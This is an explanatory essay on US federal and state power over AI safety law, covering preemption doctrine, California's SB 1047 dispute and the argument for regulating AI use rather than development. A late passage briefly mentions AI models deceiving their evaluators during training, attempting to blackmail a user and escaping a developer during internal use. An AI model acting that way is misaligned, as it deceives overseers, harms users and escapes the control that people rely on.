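# Federal and State Authority over AI Safety Rules in the United States, and the Argument That Developers Should Not Be the Target

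## How power over AI rules is divided, and whom the rules can bind

Both Congress and the state legislatures can regulate artificial intelligence in the United States. Since 2023, politicians, companies and advocates have fought over whether Congress or the states should write AI safety rules, and whom those rules should bind. One camp wants to impose legal duties on the companies that build AI models, while another wants the law to reach only the businesses and people who use or misuse those models. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on the safety of AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. Most of the legal concepts in the argument are much older than AI.

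### What the states and Congress can each do

The Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people. In a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering*, the Supreme Court reasoned that listing some powers implies that the federal government lacks others.

A state does not need a list of specific powers to make laws. It has a general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents, which lawyers call the police power. A state legislature can license doctors or punish fraud without citing a clause that permits it, and it can pass an AI law the same way.

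Congress must base its laws on a power granted by the Constitution. For AI, that is usually the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. In *Preemption, Explained*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, the appellate lawyer William Jay says this power is still very broad for technology, even though the Supreme Court began limiting it again in the mid-1990s. But he says a sweeping federal ban on state AI laws might be challenged if it reached malpractice standards, including whether a doctor should use AI to make a diagnosis, because states have traditionally regulated medicine.

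Federal and state powers overlap a good deal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, offers a rule of thumb that the states' case is strongest on purely local questions of health and safety, and the federal case on interstate commerce and national security. Airport noise involves both, because planes cross state lines but the noise disturbs local residents. Similarly, a company in California sells one AI model to the whole country, and the harm may fall on one person in Ohio. In *AI Federalism* (2025), Bullock considers building the most advanced models to be largely an interstate matter that the federal government would ideally regulate.

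### How federal law displaces state law

When valid federal law conflicts with state law, the federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Lawyers call this preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, classifies preemption by how Congress shows its intent.

Preemption is express when Congress writes its intention to override state law into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court later used that clause to stop a state from policing how airlines advertised their fares.

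Field preemption doesn't require a clause that expressly overrides state law. If federal regulation of a subject is thorough enough, courts can infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate it, and even state rules that agree with the federal ones are then invalid. Nuclear safety is the standard example. But a preempted field can be narrower than it sounds. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until the country had somewhere to put the spent fuel, because the state was concerned with the plants' economics, not radiation.

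Conflict preemption covers two situations. In the first, a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law. The Supreme Court's example is a federal law that forbids selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that forbids selling those with less than 8%. In the second, a company could obey both, but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Judges have much more latitude in the second situation, and several current justices distrust this kind of preemption because it sends courts looking for purposes that Congress never put into the text.

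Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power. Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and that in 2016 it seemed to drop it for statutes with an express preemption clause. Lower courts have since disagreed about how much of the presumption survives. Drafters of an AI bill therefore cannot count on it to resolve vague wording.

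The power to preempt state law comes from Congress, and a federal agency can displace state law only with authority that a statute has given it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Federal Communications Commission wanted state regulators to use its method of depreciating telephone equipment when they set local rates. The Communications Act of 1934 splits authority over communications between the federal government and the states, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stepping In* (2025) describes, and it denied the commission jurisdiction over service within a state. The commission argued that its method served national policy better. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument, writing, "An agency may not confer power upon itself." A president therefore cannot remove state AI laws by order, but can tell agencies to use the powers they already have and can send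 lawyers to argue that a state law violates the Constitution, for instance under the dormant Commerce Clause, the court doctrine that limits state burdens on interstate trade even when Congress has not acted.

Scholars disagree about whether *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) requires Congress to put something in place of the state laws it removes. In that case the Court struck down a statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not itself forbid anyone to bet. The Court held that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, and that it preempts state law by giving private parties a duty or a right that state law cannot take away. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, take the Court to require a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, answers that a right alone is enough, such as an airline's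 right to be free of state fare rules, and that the Court has never thrown out an express preemption clause for having too little federal regulation to accompany it. Riggs seems to be right about the doctrine, but past practice supports Fu and Phillips-Robins, since Congress has usually written a federal rule before removing the state ones. Riggs also agrees that broad preemption with no federal standard would be a bad idea.

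### Ceilings and floors

Preemption can also be partial. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious safety incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, and one state required a report within 3. If the federal law sets a ceiling, states may not impose stricter requirements, and a developer that reports on day 14 has broken no law. If the federal law sets a floor, the state's stricter rule survives, and the developer must report to the state by day 3 and to the federal agency by day 15. A state deadline of 30 days would not give companies more time under either arrangement, because they would still have to meet the federal deadline.

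The hard case is a federal statute that does not mention state law. A developer that reports within 3 days meets both the state and federal deadlines. But a court might decide that Congress chose 15 days on purpose, perhaps to let companies find out what happened before they report it, and that the shorter state deadline defeats that purpose. Similarly, in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court found that federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, so it blocked a lawsuit over a car that had no driver's airbag. In 2011 it allowed a lawsuit over a rear seatbelt. Federal rules had given carmakers a choice there too, but the Court did not think that choice was an important federal aim.

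Congress can avoid the guesswork by stating in a statute which state rules it allows. A clause that forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones makes the federal rules a ceiling. Such wording overrode some California slaughterhouse rules even though the slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets. Other statutes make the federal rules a floor by treating a state law as consistent with federal law whenever it protects consumers better. Congress can also mix the two approaches. When it took over vehicle emission standards in 1967, it overrode the states but let California alone ask for a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that carmakers found they could cope with two standards but not more.

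### Developer, deployer, user

Consider a program that screens applications for rental apartments. Three parties stand behind it, and each knows and controls different things.

The developer trains the model by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, using a large body of data. It knows what went into the training and what its own tests found, including any dangerous abilities, but it probably doesn't know about this apartment building. It decides which safeguards to build, how to protect the weights from theft, and whether to release the model.

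The deployer here is the property company that builds the model into its leasing process. The company knows what the tool is for and which applicants it turns away, and it can notice if the rejections fall mostly on one group. It chooses what information the model receives and whether a person reviews the result, but it can rarely examine how the model was trained.

The user is the clerk at the keyboard, who controls the request and decides whether to follow the answer. With a general chatbot, the user may be the only one of the three who knows the request's real purpose, which is what people worry about when they talk about misuse. Most of the rules would protect the applicant, who is not part of the chain.

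Companies often have more than one role. A developer that runs its own chatbot is also a deployer. If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can download them, and a business that substantially retrains the model becomes a developer too. The original developer can no longer monitor how people use the copies or switch them off.

Most laws aimed at developers cover only the largest, usually identified by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A general-purpose model whose training used more than that counts as a frontier model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach the threshold. Legislators like the measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it measures only what goes into training, and a better training method produces a more capable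 model from the same number of operations.

### Development rules, use rules, and law that covers everyone

Development rules, such as California's requirement that large developers disclose their safety policies, govern how a model is built, tested or released. Use rules govern what people do with a model afterwards, as when Illinois forbids the use of AI to provide therapy. Use rules have been far more common so far. By the count that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite, 41 states passed 107 laws about AI in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Only Colorado imposed extensive duties on development, in an act that covered both developers and deployers wherever AI helped to make decisions about housing, jobs, health care or schooling. A federal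 court blocked enforcement in April 2026, before the act was due to take effect.

Supporters of use rules often explain the distinction with cars. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, says a state may set its own speed limits but should not redesign the engine, because drivers in every other state would have to use it. The analogy fairly describes who feels the effects of a rule, but it is weaker as history. California's emission waiver let one state influence engine design for decades, and the national car market survived.

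The third category is generally applicable law, which does not mention any technology. Fraud is a crime whether a person or a model writes the fraudulent letter. Negligence, product liability and discrimination law also apply whether or not AI is involved. Most preemption proposals preserve such laws through a savings clause, a list of the state laws that are not preempted. Courts have drawn a similar line without such a clause. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), the Supreme Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines, in a market that federal law otherwise occupied, because the antitrust law applied to all businesses rather than targeting gas.

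A savings clause protects state law less than it seems to. The federal car-safety statute had one, under which complying with federal standards exempted nobody from liability under common law, the law that judges make case by case. In the airbag case, the Court relied on that clause to read the statute's preemption provision narrowly, but still blocked the lawsuit because it conflicted with federal aims.

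It is also unclear which laws count as "generally applicable," and Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds very little agreement among experts. One plausible test, which Just Security describes, is whether a law singles out AI systems. But part of Texas's 2025 AI law merely clarifies that existing antidiscrimination law applies to AI systems. On a literal reading, that provision singles out AI because it names it, yet it adds no requirements for AI companies beyond those in the older law. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, on the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws, suggests that courts faced with ambiguity might spare general laws and strike down only those with AI as their direct subject. Even under that approach, the Texas provision would be at risk of being struck down.

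### The two disputes together

Who should write AI rules is a separate question from whom the rules should bind. Bullock leans toward federal duties on developers, provided Congress displaces state laws only as far as its own policies reach. Others may want the states to impose those duties, either on principle or because Congress has not. a16z would let states regulate only harmful uses within their borders and would reserve regulation of model development for Congress. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* would have every level of government enforce existing law, and the Cato Institute likewise stresses that existing law covers much of the feared fraud and discrimination.

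These positions produce unexpected alliances and splits. Bullock and a16z both regard development as mainly a national matter, but a16z supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have barred most state AI laws, while Bullock opposed it partly because it supplied no federal rules in their place. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, jointly released a draft bill to displace state rules on model development for three years. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Valerie Foushee, the Democratic co-chair of a House commission on AI, denounced any attempt to preempt the states, and that Anthropic, an AI developer such a bill would shield from state rules, asked that courts read the preemption narrowly. Republicans have split as well. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains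 Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Trump administration pressured its own allies in Florida and Utah to discourage state AI laws there.

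## The dispute over California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 the leading AI developers asked Congress to regulate them. In May, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman recommended in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government license advanced models. In July, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading companies the same month, and in October President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Members of Congress introduced several bills on frontier models, but none became law.

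Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the California Senate, published an outline of a state bill in September 2023 and introduced it as SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024), and the legislature approved the final version at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Much of the criticism concerned drafts that the legislature later changed, so this section starts with the final text.

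### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company that retrained a covered model also became a developer if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar minimums would have risen only with inflation.

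The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; harm on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, where the conduct would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of similar gravity. The bill excluded cases where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere.

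Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company had to publish a copy, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. The shutdown duty covered only training and the copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights did not have to switch off other people's copies.

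Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release, it had to undergo an outside audit and produce a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer every year. It also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, to the state attorney general. Other provisions protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

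"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which asks what a careful person or company would have done. If an attacker had used a covered model to black out a city's power grid and caused $600 million of damage, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer broke one of its duties. To judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have weighed the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A developer that had followed a good protocol would have had a strong defense, though not a guaranteed one.

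Only the attorney general could have sued to enforce these duties. Civil penalties would have been capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that had just reached the threshold. They would have applied only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against any violation, even before anyone had been hurt.

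### Who should write the rules

OpenAI (2024) argued against state action in a letter to Wiener on August 21. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that frontier models needed federal rules because the dangers the bill addressed, such as biological and nuclear weapons, were matters of national security. He said the people who understood those dangers worked in federal agencies, and he feared that states would compete for a small pool of experts. He also objected to a "patchwork", the industry's word for differing state laws that a company must obey at once. Kwon would have let states handle issues such as hiring bias and deepfakes, along with the building of data centers and power plants.

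Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols but not to what the protocols had to contain. The federal measures Kwon offered as an alternative were the voluntary commitments, the executive order and bills that Congress had not passed, and he did not say what should happen if Congress never passed them.

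His point about expertise was stronger, and the bill partly addressed it. It required developers to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute, the federal bodies then working on tests for dangerous capabilities, and required the state's audit rules to be consistent with that guidance.

Fortune (2024) quoted Wiener telling a broadcaster, "I agree, it should be handled at the federal level," but he added that Congress had a very poor record on technology and that California should therefore lead. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) took the same view in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it required no license and relied on companies to assess their own risks. They would have preferred federal rules, but they wrote that Congress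 was gridlocked and that the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by ending *Chevron* deference, the practice by which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

The two sides agreed on more than their letters suggest, and mostly disagreed about what a state should do while Congress did nothing. Several members of Congress favored waiting. Fortune (2024) reported that eight of them urged Newsom to veto the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained to Wiener that the bill addressed hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes.

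Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the legislature was handling those subjects in separate bills, and listed nine. He wrote that Congress had passed no major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks, apart from the law to ban TikTok. He also recalled that Altman had proposed licensing, which went further than anything in SB 1047.

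Lofgren also warned that companies might leave California or stop releasing models there. Wiener answered that leaving would not help them, because the bill covered any developer that did business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such condition. It seems to have been right, since even the final definition of a developer does not mention California. A court might have read that condition into the bill, but its absence let opponents argue that the state was regulating the whole country, which the dormant Commerce Clause might forbid.

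### Models or applications

The other dispute was over whether to regulate models at all. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and the public would lose useful products along with dangerous ones. He wanted regulators to look at applications, where they can see what a product is for and how it might fail. He drew on the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety is a property of an application and that nobody can establish it by examining the model alone.

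Ng added that nobody knew how to build a model that people could not use for harm. Users could retrain an open model until its safety training was gone, and they could get past a closed model's safeguards with cleverly written prompts.

Investors made a more legal version of the argument. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on August 2 that federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, so a law aimed at the technology would add little to laws that punish bad conduct. The firm wrote that regulation of technology companies normally starts when a product reaches consumers, and that researchers are free to work and publish before then. In a letter also signed by roughly 140 AI startups, the startup accelerator Y Combinator placed responsibility for misuse "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them", as quoted in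 Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected mainly on behalf of open-source developers and academic researchers. She wrote that the bill would "unnecessarily penalize developers" in an op-ed that CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* quoted with approval.

Ng's motor analogy fits strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm however careful it was, but SB 1047 did not impose strict liability. Ng was writing about an earlier draft, which included a category of "hazardous capability" that the final text dropped. The August version required only reasonable care. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, replied to Li that developers did not have to predict every use of a model, only to put reasonable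 safeguards in place against a short list of severe harms.

Anthropic disputed the analogy itself when it wrote to the legislature in July. Courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, it argued, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent that. An AI model is different because its developer can in principle train it to refuse to help. Ng's point about retraining and clever prompts weakens this argument, since refusals often fail, but doesn't defeat it. A developer that can't make a model perfectly safe can still choose how carefully to test it and whether to publish the weights.

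Andreessen Horowitz's point about criminal law leaves out timing. Criminal law punishes the person who built the weapon, usually after the fact, whereas Wiener wanted someone to check beforehand whether a model would help build it. Supporters also thought that developers who did not check should bear part of the cost. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* described liability as the way a free market makes participants take responsibility, even for unintended results.

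Some of the dispute was about facts. Andreessen Horowitz feared that the bill would soon cover startups, saying that many had raised more than $100 million, but money raised from investors is not the same as the cost of training one model. The firm also counted three existing models above the bill's lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to retraining a model the bill already covered, and Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations.

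Wiener overstated his case as well. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he fairly corrected his critics by noting that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. But he also said the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had then occurred. Anthropic read the same draft as allowing large penalties without any harm, and the final bill still allowed injunctions before harm occurred.

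### Anthropic and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23 that it did not support the bill as written, but would if the legislature adopted a list of changes. It agreed that the largest developers should have to publish safety protocols and tell the truth about them, but objected to the state deciding in advance what a good protocol contained. The draft required tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, created a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance, and let the state seek large penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic's own safety policy had taken months to write, and the first product launch under it had exposed many ambiguities, so the company doubted that a new agency would know which precautions worked.

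Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would write whatever protocol they thought best, and the state would act before a catastrophe only if a protocol was missing or dishonest, or if danger was imminent. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had set the events in motion. Anthropic also wanted developers to have 15 days rather than 72 hours to report incidents, so that staff could deal with an incident before writing about it.

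Anthropic took a third position in the argument over whom the law should bind. Unlike Y Combinator, it accepted that the law should put duties on developers because of what users might do with a model, but it wanted most of the legal pressure to come after a disaster. The weakness of this plan is that a developer's assets may not cover the damage from a catastrophe, and a penalty that a company cannot pay deters it less.

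In mid-August the legislature adopted many of these requests. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed the Frontier Model Division and the requirement that officers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and narrowed the penalties the state could seek before harm occurred. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, within the Government Operations Agency, would approve the agency's rules. The bill kept the 72-hour deadline and the duties on computing clusters.

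Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. It still worried about vague auditing rules and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions. Amodei, who signed the letter, took a position close to Wiener's on federal versus state action. He wrote that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle catastrophic risks, but he was concerned that Congress would not act in time, and he thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

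The amendments did not win over the other opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements on August 19 but wrote that substantial problems remained with the bill's underlying construct. Google, Meta and OpenAI also stayed opposed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarized the industry's complaint that the bill regulated model development rather than the harms people caused by using models. No amendment could have met that objection without changing the bill's basic approach.

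### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. His short message accepted some points and rejected others, so both camps could find support in it.

He directly rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the national security risks of AI, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

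His clearest objection was to the size threshold. He argued that covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. The final text was open to this criticism because the Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations that brought a model under the law, but not removed the minimum training cost of $100 million. A dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law whatever the agency learned about it.

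Newsom was less clear on whether the law should bind developers. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is close to Ng's argument. But Newsom also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not write that developers should be exempt, and his point about smaller models would, if anything, have put more developers under the law.

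The two complaints in Newsom's veto message are hard to satisfy together. A rule based on the setting misses a general chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen, because nobody would class an ordinary chatbot subscription as a high-risk deployment. A rule that reached every dangerous model of any size would need some way to find them, and the message does not suggest one. Newsom asked for a framework based on evidence about where AI systems were heading, and cited the AI Safety Institute's work on guidance, although the bill already told developers to consider that guidance. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener found it contradictory to say that the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. He also complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while the legislature could still have amended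 the bill.

Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days addressing what he called specific, known risks. According to Fortune (2024), he also proposed that a group of researchers led by Li develop guardrails for later legislation, and he wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk settings and critical decisions.

Colorado had already enacted a law of roughly that kind, SB 24-205, in May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described it as the first comprehensive AI law in the country and as dealing mostly with discrimination. Coverage depended on the kind of decision that AI helped to make, regardless of the amount of computing behind the model. A small program for screening tenants could fall under the act, while a frontier model's ability to help design a weapon would not bring it under the act.

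Colorado put legal duties on both developers and deployers, with no size threshold, for harms that had little to do with catastrophe. A comparable California bill in 2024, AB 2930, would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to record the intended use, the makeup of the data and the rigor of the statistical analysis. Both measures started from the application but also covered the people who built it, so they do not fit the simple choice between regulating models and regulating applications. They were no easier to defend, as the lawsuit over Colorado's act later showed. California legislated on frontier developers again in 2025, with SB 53.

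## The case for regulating use instead of development, and the replies to it

Four months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz turned its objections to that bill into a principle for all AI legislation. Matt Perault (2025) set out the principle in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published on January 27, a week after President Trump took office and while state legislatures were opening their new sessions. Perault thought the main question had shifted from whether to regulate AI to whether to regulate how companies build it or what people do with it, and he urged legislators to regulate use.

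Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has money at stake. Its funds invest in AI companies, and Matt Perault runs its AI policy and helps those companies with theirs, according to CSIS's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation*. Development rules would cost some of those companies money. The firm replies in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would also lose if unsafe products set off a public backlash. That gives it a reason to want safe products, but a fund could still profit from a company whose model harms people who never bought anything from that company.

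### Perault's argument

Perault begins with how the law has treated earlier technologies. No single law dictates how companies build computers, but a person who uses one to commit a crime is still guilty. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, though legislators have never written a separate code for making hammers. Congress put no duties on the internet's protocols, the shared technical rules that let computers exchange data, web pages and email. People who broke the law online were liable whatever software they used.

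Perault then argues that generally applicable law on fraud, discrimination and deceptive business practices already covers most of what people fear from AI. He concedes that enforcement may need more money, that prosecutors may need technical training to build these cases, and that agencies may have to share information better. But he argues that none of this requires a new law on how to build a model.

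He also argues that development rules would hurt startups and consumers. A startup that wants to train a model already has to find computing power and scarce engineers, and unlike a large company, it cannot assign dozens of lawyers to a new compliance regime. The rules would therefore protect the largest companies from competition and leave consumers with fewer choices. Consumers would gain little, in his view, because paperwork about a model does not change whether the person who misuses it goes to prison. The firm's guide calls regulating development a "bank shot" and argues that a government should reduce fraud by prosecuting people who commit it, not by asking everyone who builds a general tool to assess whether someone might use it for fraud.

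The guide also argues that fewer developers would publish their models' weights if they had to pay for what strangers did with the models. The public would then lose the competition and outside security checks that these open models bring. a16z therefore proposes a legal presumption that the person who wrote the prompt is liable. A victim could overcome it by showing, for example, that the developer had designed the product to do wrong.

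### Hammers, protocols and airplanes

Perault's precedents are accurate but selective. Federal law has set safety standards for the design of cars since the 1960s. New drugs need federal approval before they are sold, and airliner designs need federal certification. Police still arrest drunk drivers, so rules on design and use can exist together. Software has faced similar rules. In the early 1990s, federal export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, whatever the buyer planned to do with it. In a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated*, Perault and two colleagues draw on the encryption debates to argue that development rules are hard to define, easy to get around and soon out of date. Encryption is a fair example for them, since the government had relaxed most of those controls by 2000.

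Legislators have tended to regulate design where buyers cannot see the danger, one failure can injure many people, and the manufacturer can reduce the danger, as with airliners. A hammer meets none of these conditions, and a model that drafts emails is much closer to a hammer than to an airliner. But a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in a power company's network is closer to an airliner, so comparing it to a hammer gives legislators little guidance on how to treat it.

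The internet protocols are a poor comparison with AI models for a different reason. A protocol is a published standard that nobody operates, so the designers of email's protocol could not control its use. Most leading AI developers run their models on their own servers, so they can refuse a request, record it or close the customer's account. Perault also credits a 1992 statute with helping the internet grow without regulating its protocols, but that statute concerned the National Science Foundation's network, and Congress was not choosing between regulating protocols and regulating their use.

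The history of design regulation doesn't show that AI models need the kind of approval that drugs do. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, compare AI models with drugs in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They point out that drug development is slow and that a pill does not change after it leaves the factory, while a developer can alter a model every few weeks. They think banks are a better comparison, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

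### What punishment after the fact can do

Perault is right that using AI exempts nobody from fraud or civil rights law, and for many everyday harms, such existing laws provide most of what is needed. If a lender's software rejects applicants because of their race, the applicants know which lender turned them down, a court can reach it, and it can probably pay. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) agree in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, that rules on applications and users can be highly effective when victims can identify a defendant within the court's reach.

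Many AI harms don't meet that condition. Curl and Rozenshtein mention harms caused by foreign adversaries or anonymous criminals, and harms for which no single defendant is responsible. Longer sentences would not help much, because research on deterrence finds that the likelihood of punishment matters far more than its severity. Victims also have to seek compensation after the loss, and someone who has lost $200 will rarely hire a lawyer. a16z partly accepts this problem in its guide, which says that laws against harmful use do little unless agencies have the staff and money to enforce them. It adds that legislators will be tempted to regulate development if enforcement fails, since it is easier to check paperwork than to prosecute a crime.

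Punishment comes too late after a mass-casualty attack. A court can order a thief to return money but cannot undo an epidemic, and a person willing to start one may not care about prison. On cyberattacks, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* argues that AI strengthens defenders as well as attackers, so it adds no new risk overall. That is plausible where a defender can use a model to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. The argument does not apply to biological weapons, because making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than patching software. The roadmap itself suggests that a federal office test models for help with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks and for the ability to evade human control, which means examining models before anyone has committed a crime with them.

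Punishment also depends on evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts sometimes cannot determine what caused an injury even in controlled medical settings, and argues that they will be unable to do so for frontier systems unless developers keep thorough records of how they built them. Requiring such records would be a form of the development regulation Perault opposes, but it would make the enforcement he prefers work better.

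Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, because a worrying test result may become evidence against them. The public depends heavily on the same companies to discover those dangers. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the best basis for AI lawsuits but concludes that it is inadequate alone, and that the government or independent experts must check in advance whether developers are investigating the risks. a16z's guide addresses the same incentive by asking that developers face no extra liability for anticipating misuse, and that those who promptly report failures get legal protection for the reports. These changes would remove a penalty for looking but, unlike Ramakrishnan's proposal, would not have anyone check that developers had looked.

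### Safeguards that only the developer can install

Perault's claim that development rules do not protect consumers directly is true in a narrow sense, but such rules can still reduce harm. Brake standards, for example, prevent some of the deaths that reckless drivers would otherwise cause, even though they do not catch those drivers.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that prosecution should remain the main response to illegal uses of AI. But he lists tasks that only the developer can lead: checking training data for hidden vulnerabilities, making a model resist prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, watching for illicit requests, and giving the government a model to test for national security dangers before release. A business that rents access to the model can do little of this. Ball argues that if law enforcement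 simply responded to each crime, developers would have little obligation to prevent crimes, and taxpayers would pay for the response.

Some dangers arise before any customer uses the product. A model might learn during training to deceive the people who evaluate it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that users could detect this. If a model tried to blackmail its user, a rule on users would apply to the victim. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or a saboteur on the staff might disable the company's internal safety systems. Developers also use their strongest models internally before selling them, and in 2026 Ramakrishnan cited a model that had escaped from a frontier company during such use and caused trouble outside the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a use rule could cover some of these cases, for example if a developer used its own model to trade on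 the financial markets.

a16z has since moved part of the way. Its roadmap says Congress should consider requiring the developers of more powerful base models to disclose who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages it supports and what the terms of use are. This is a development rule, though a mild one. A customer could learn from it that a model speaks Portuguese, but not whether the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities or what it found.

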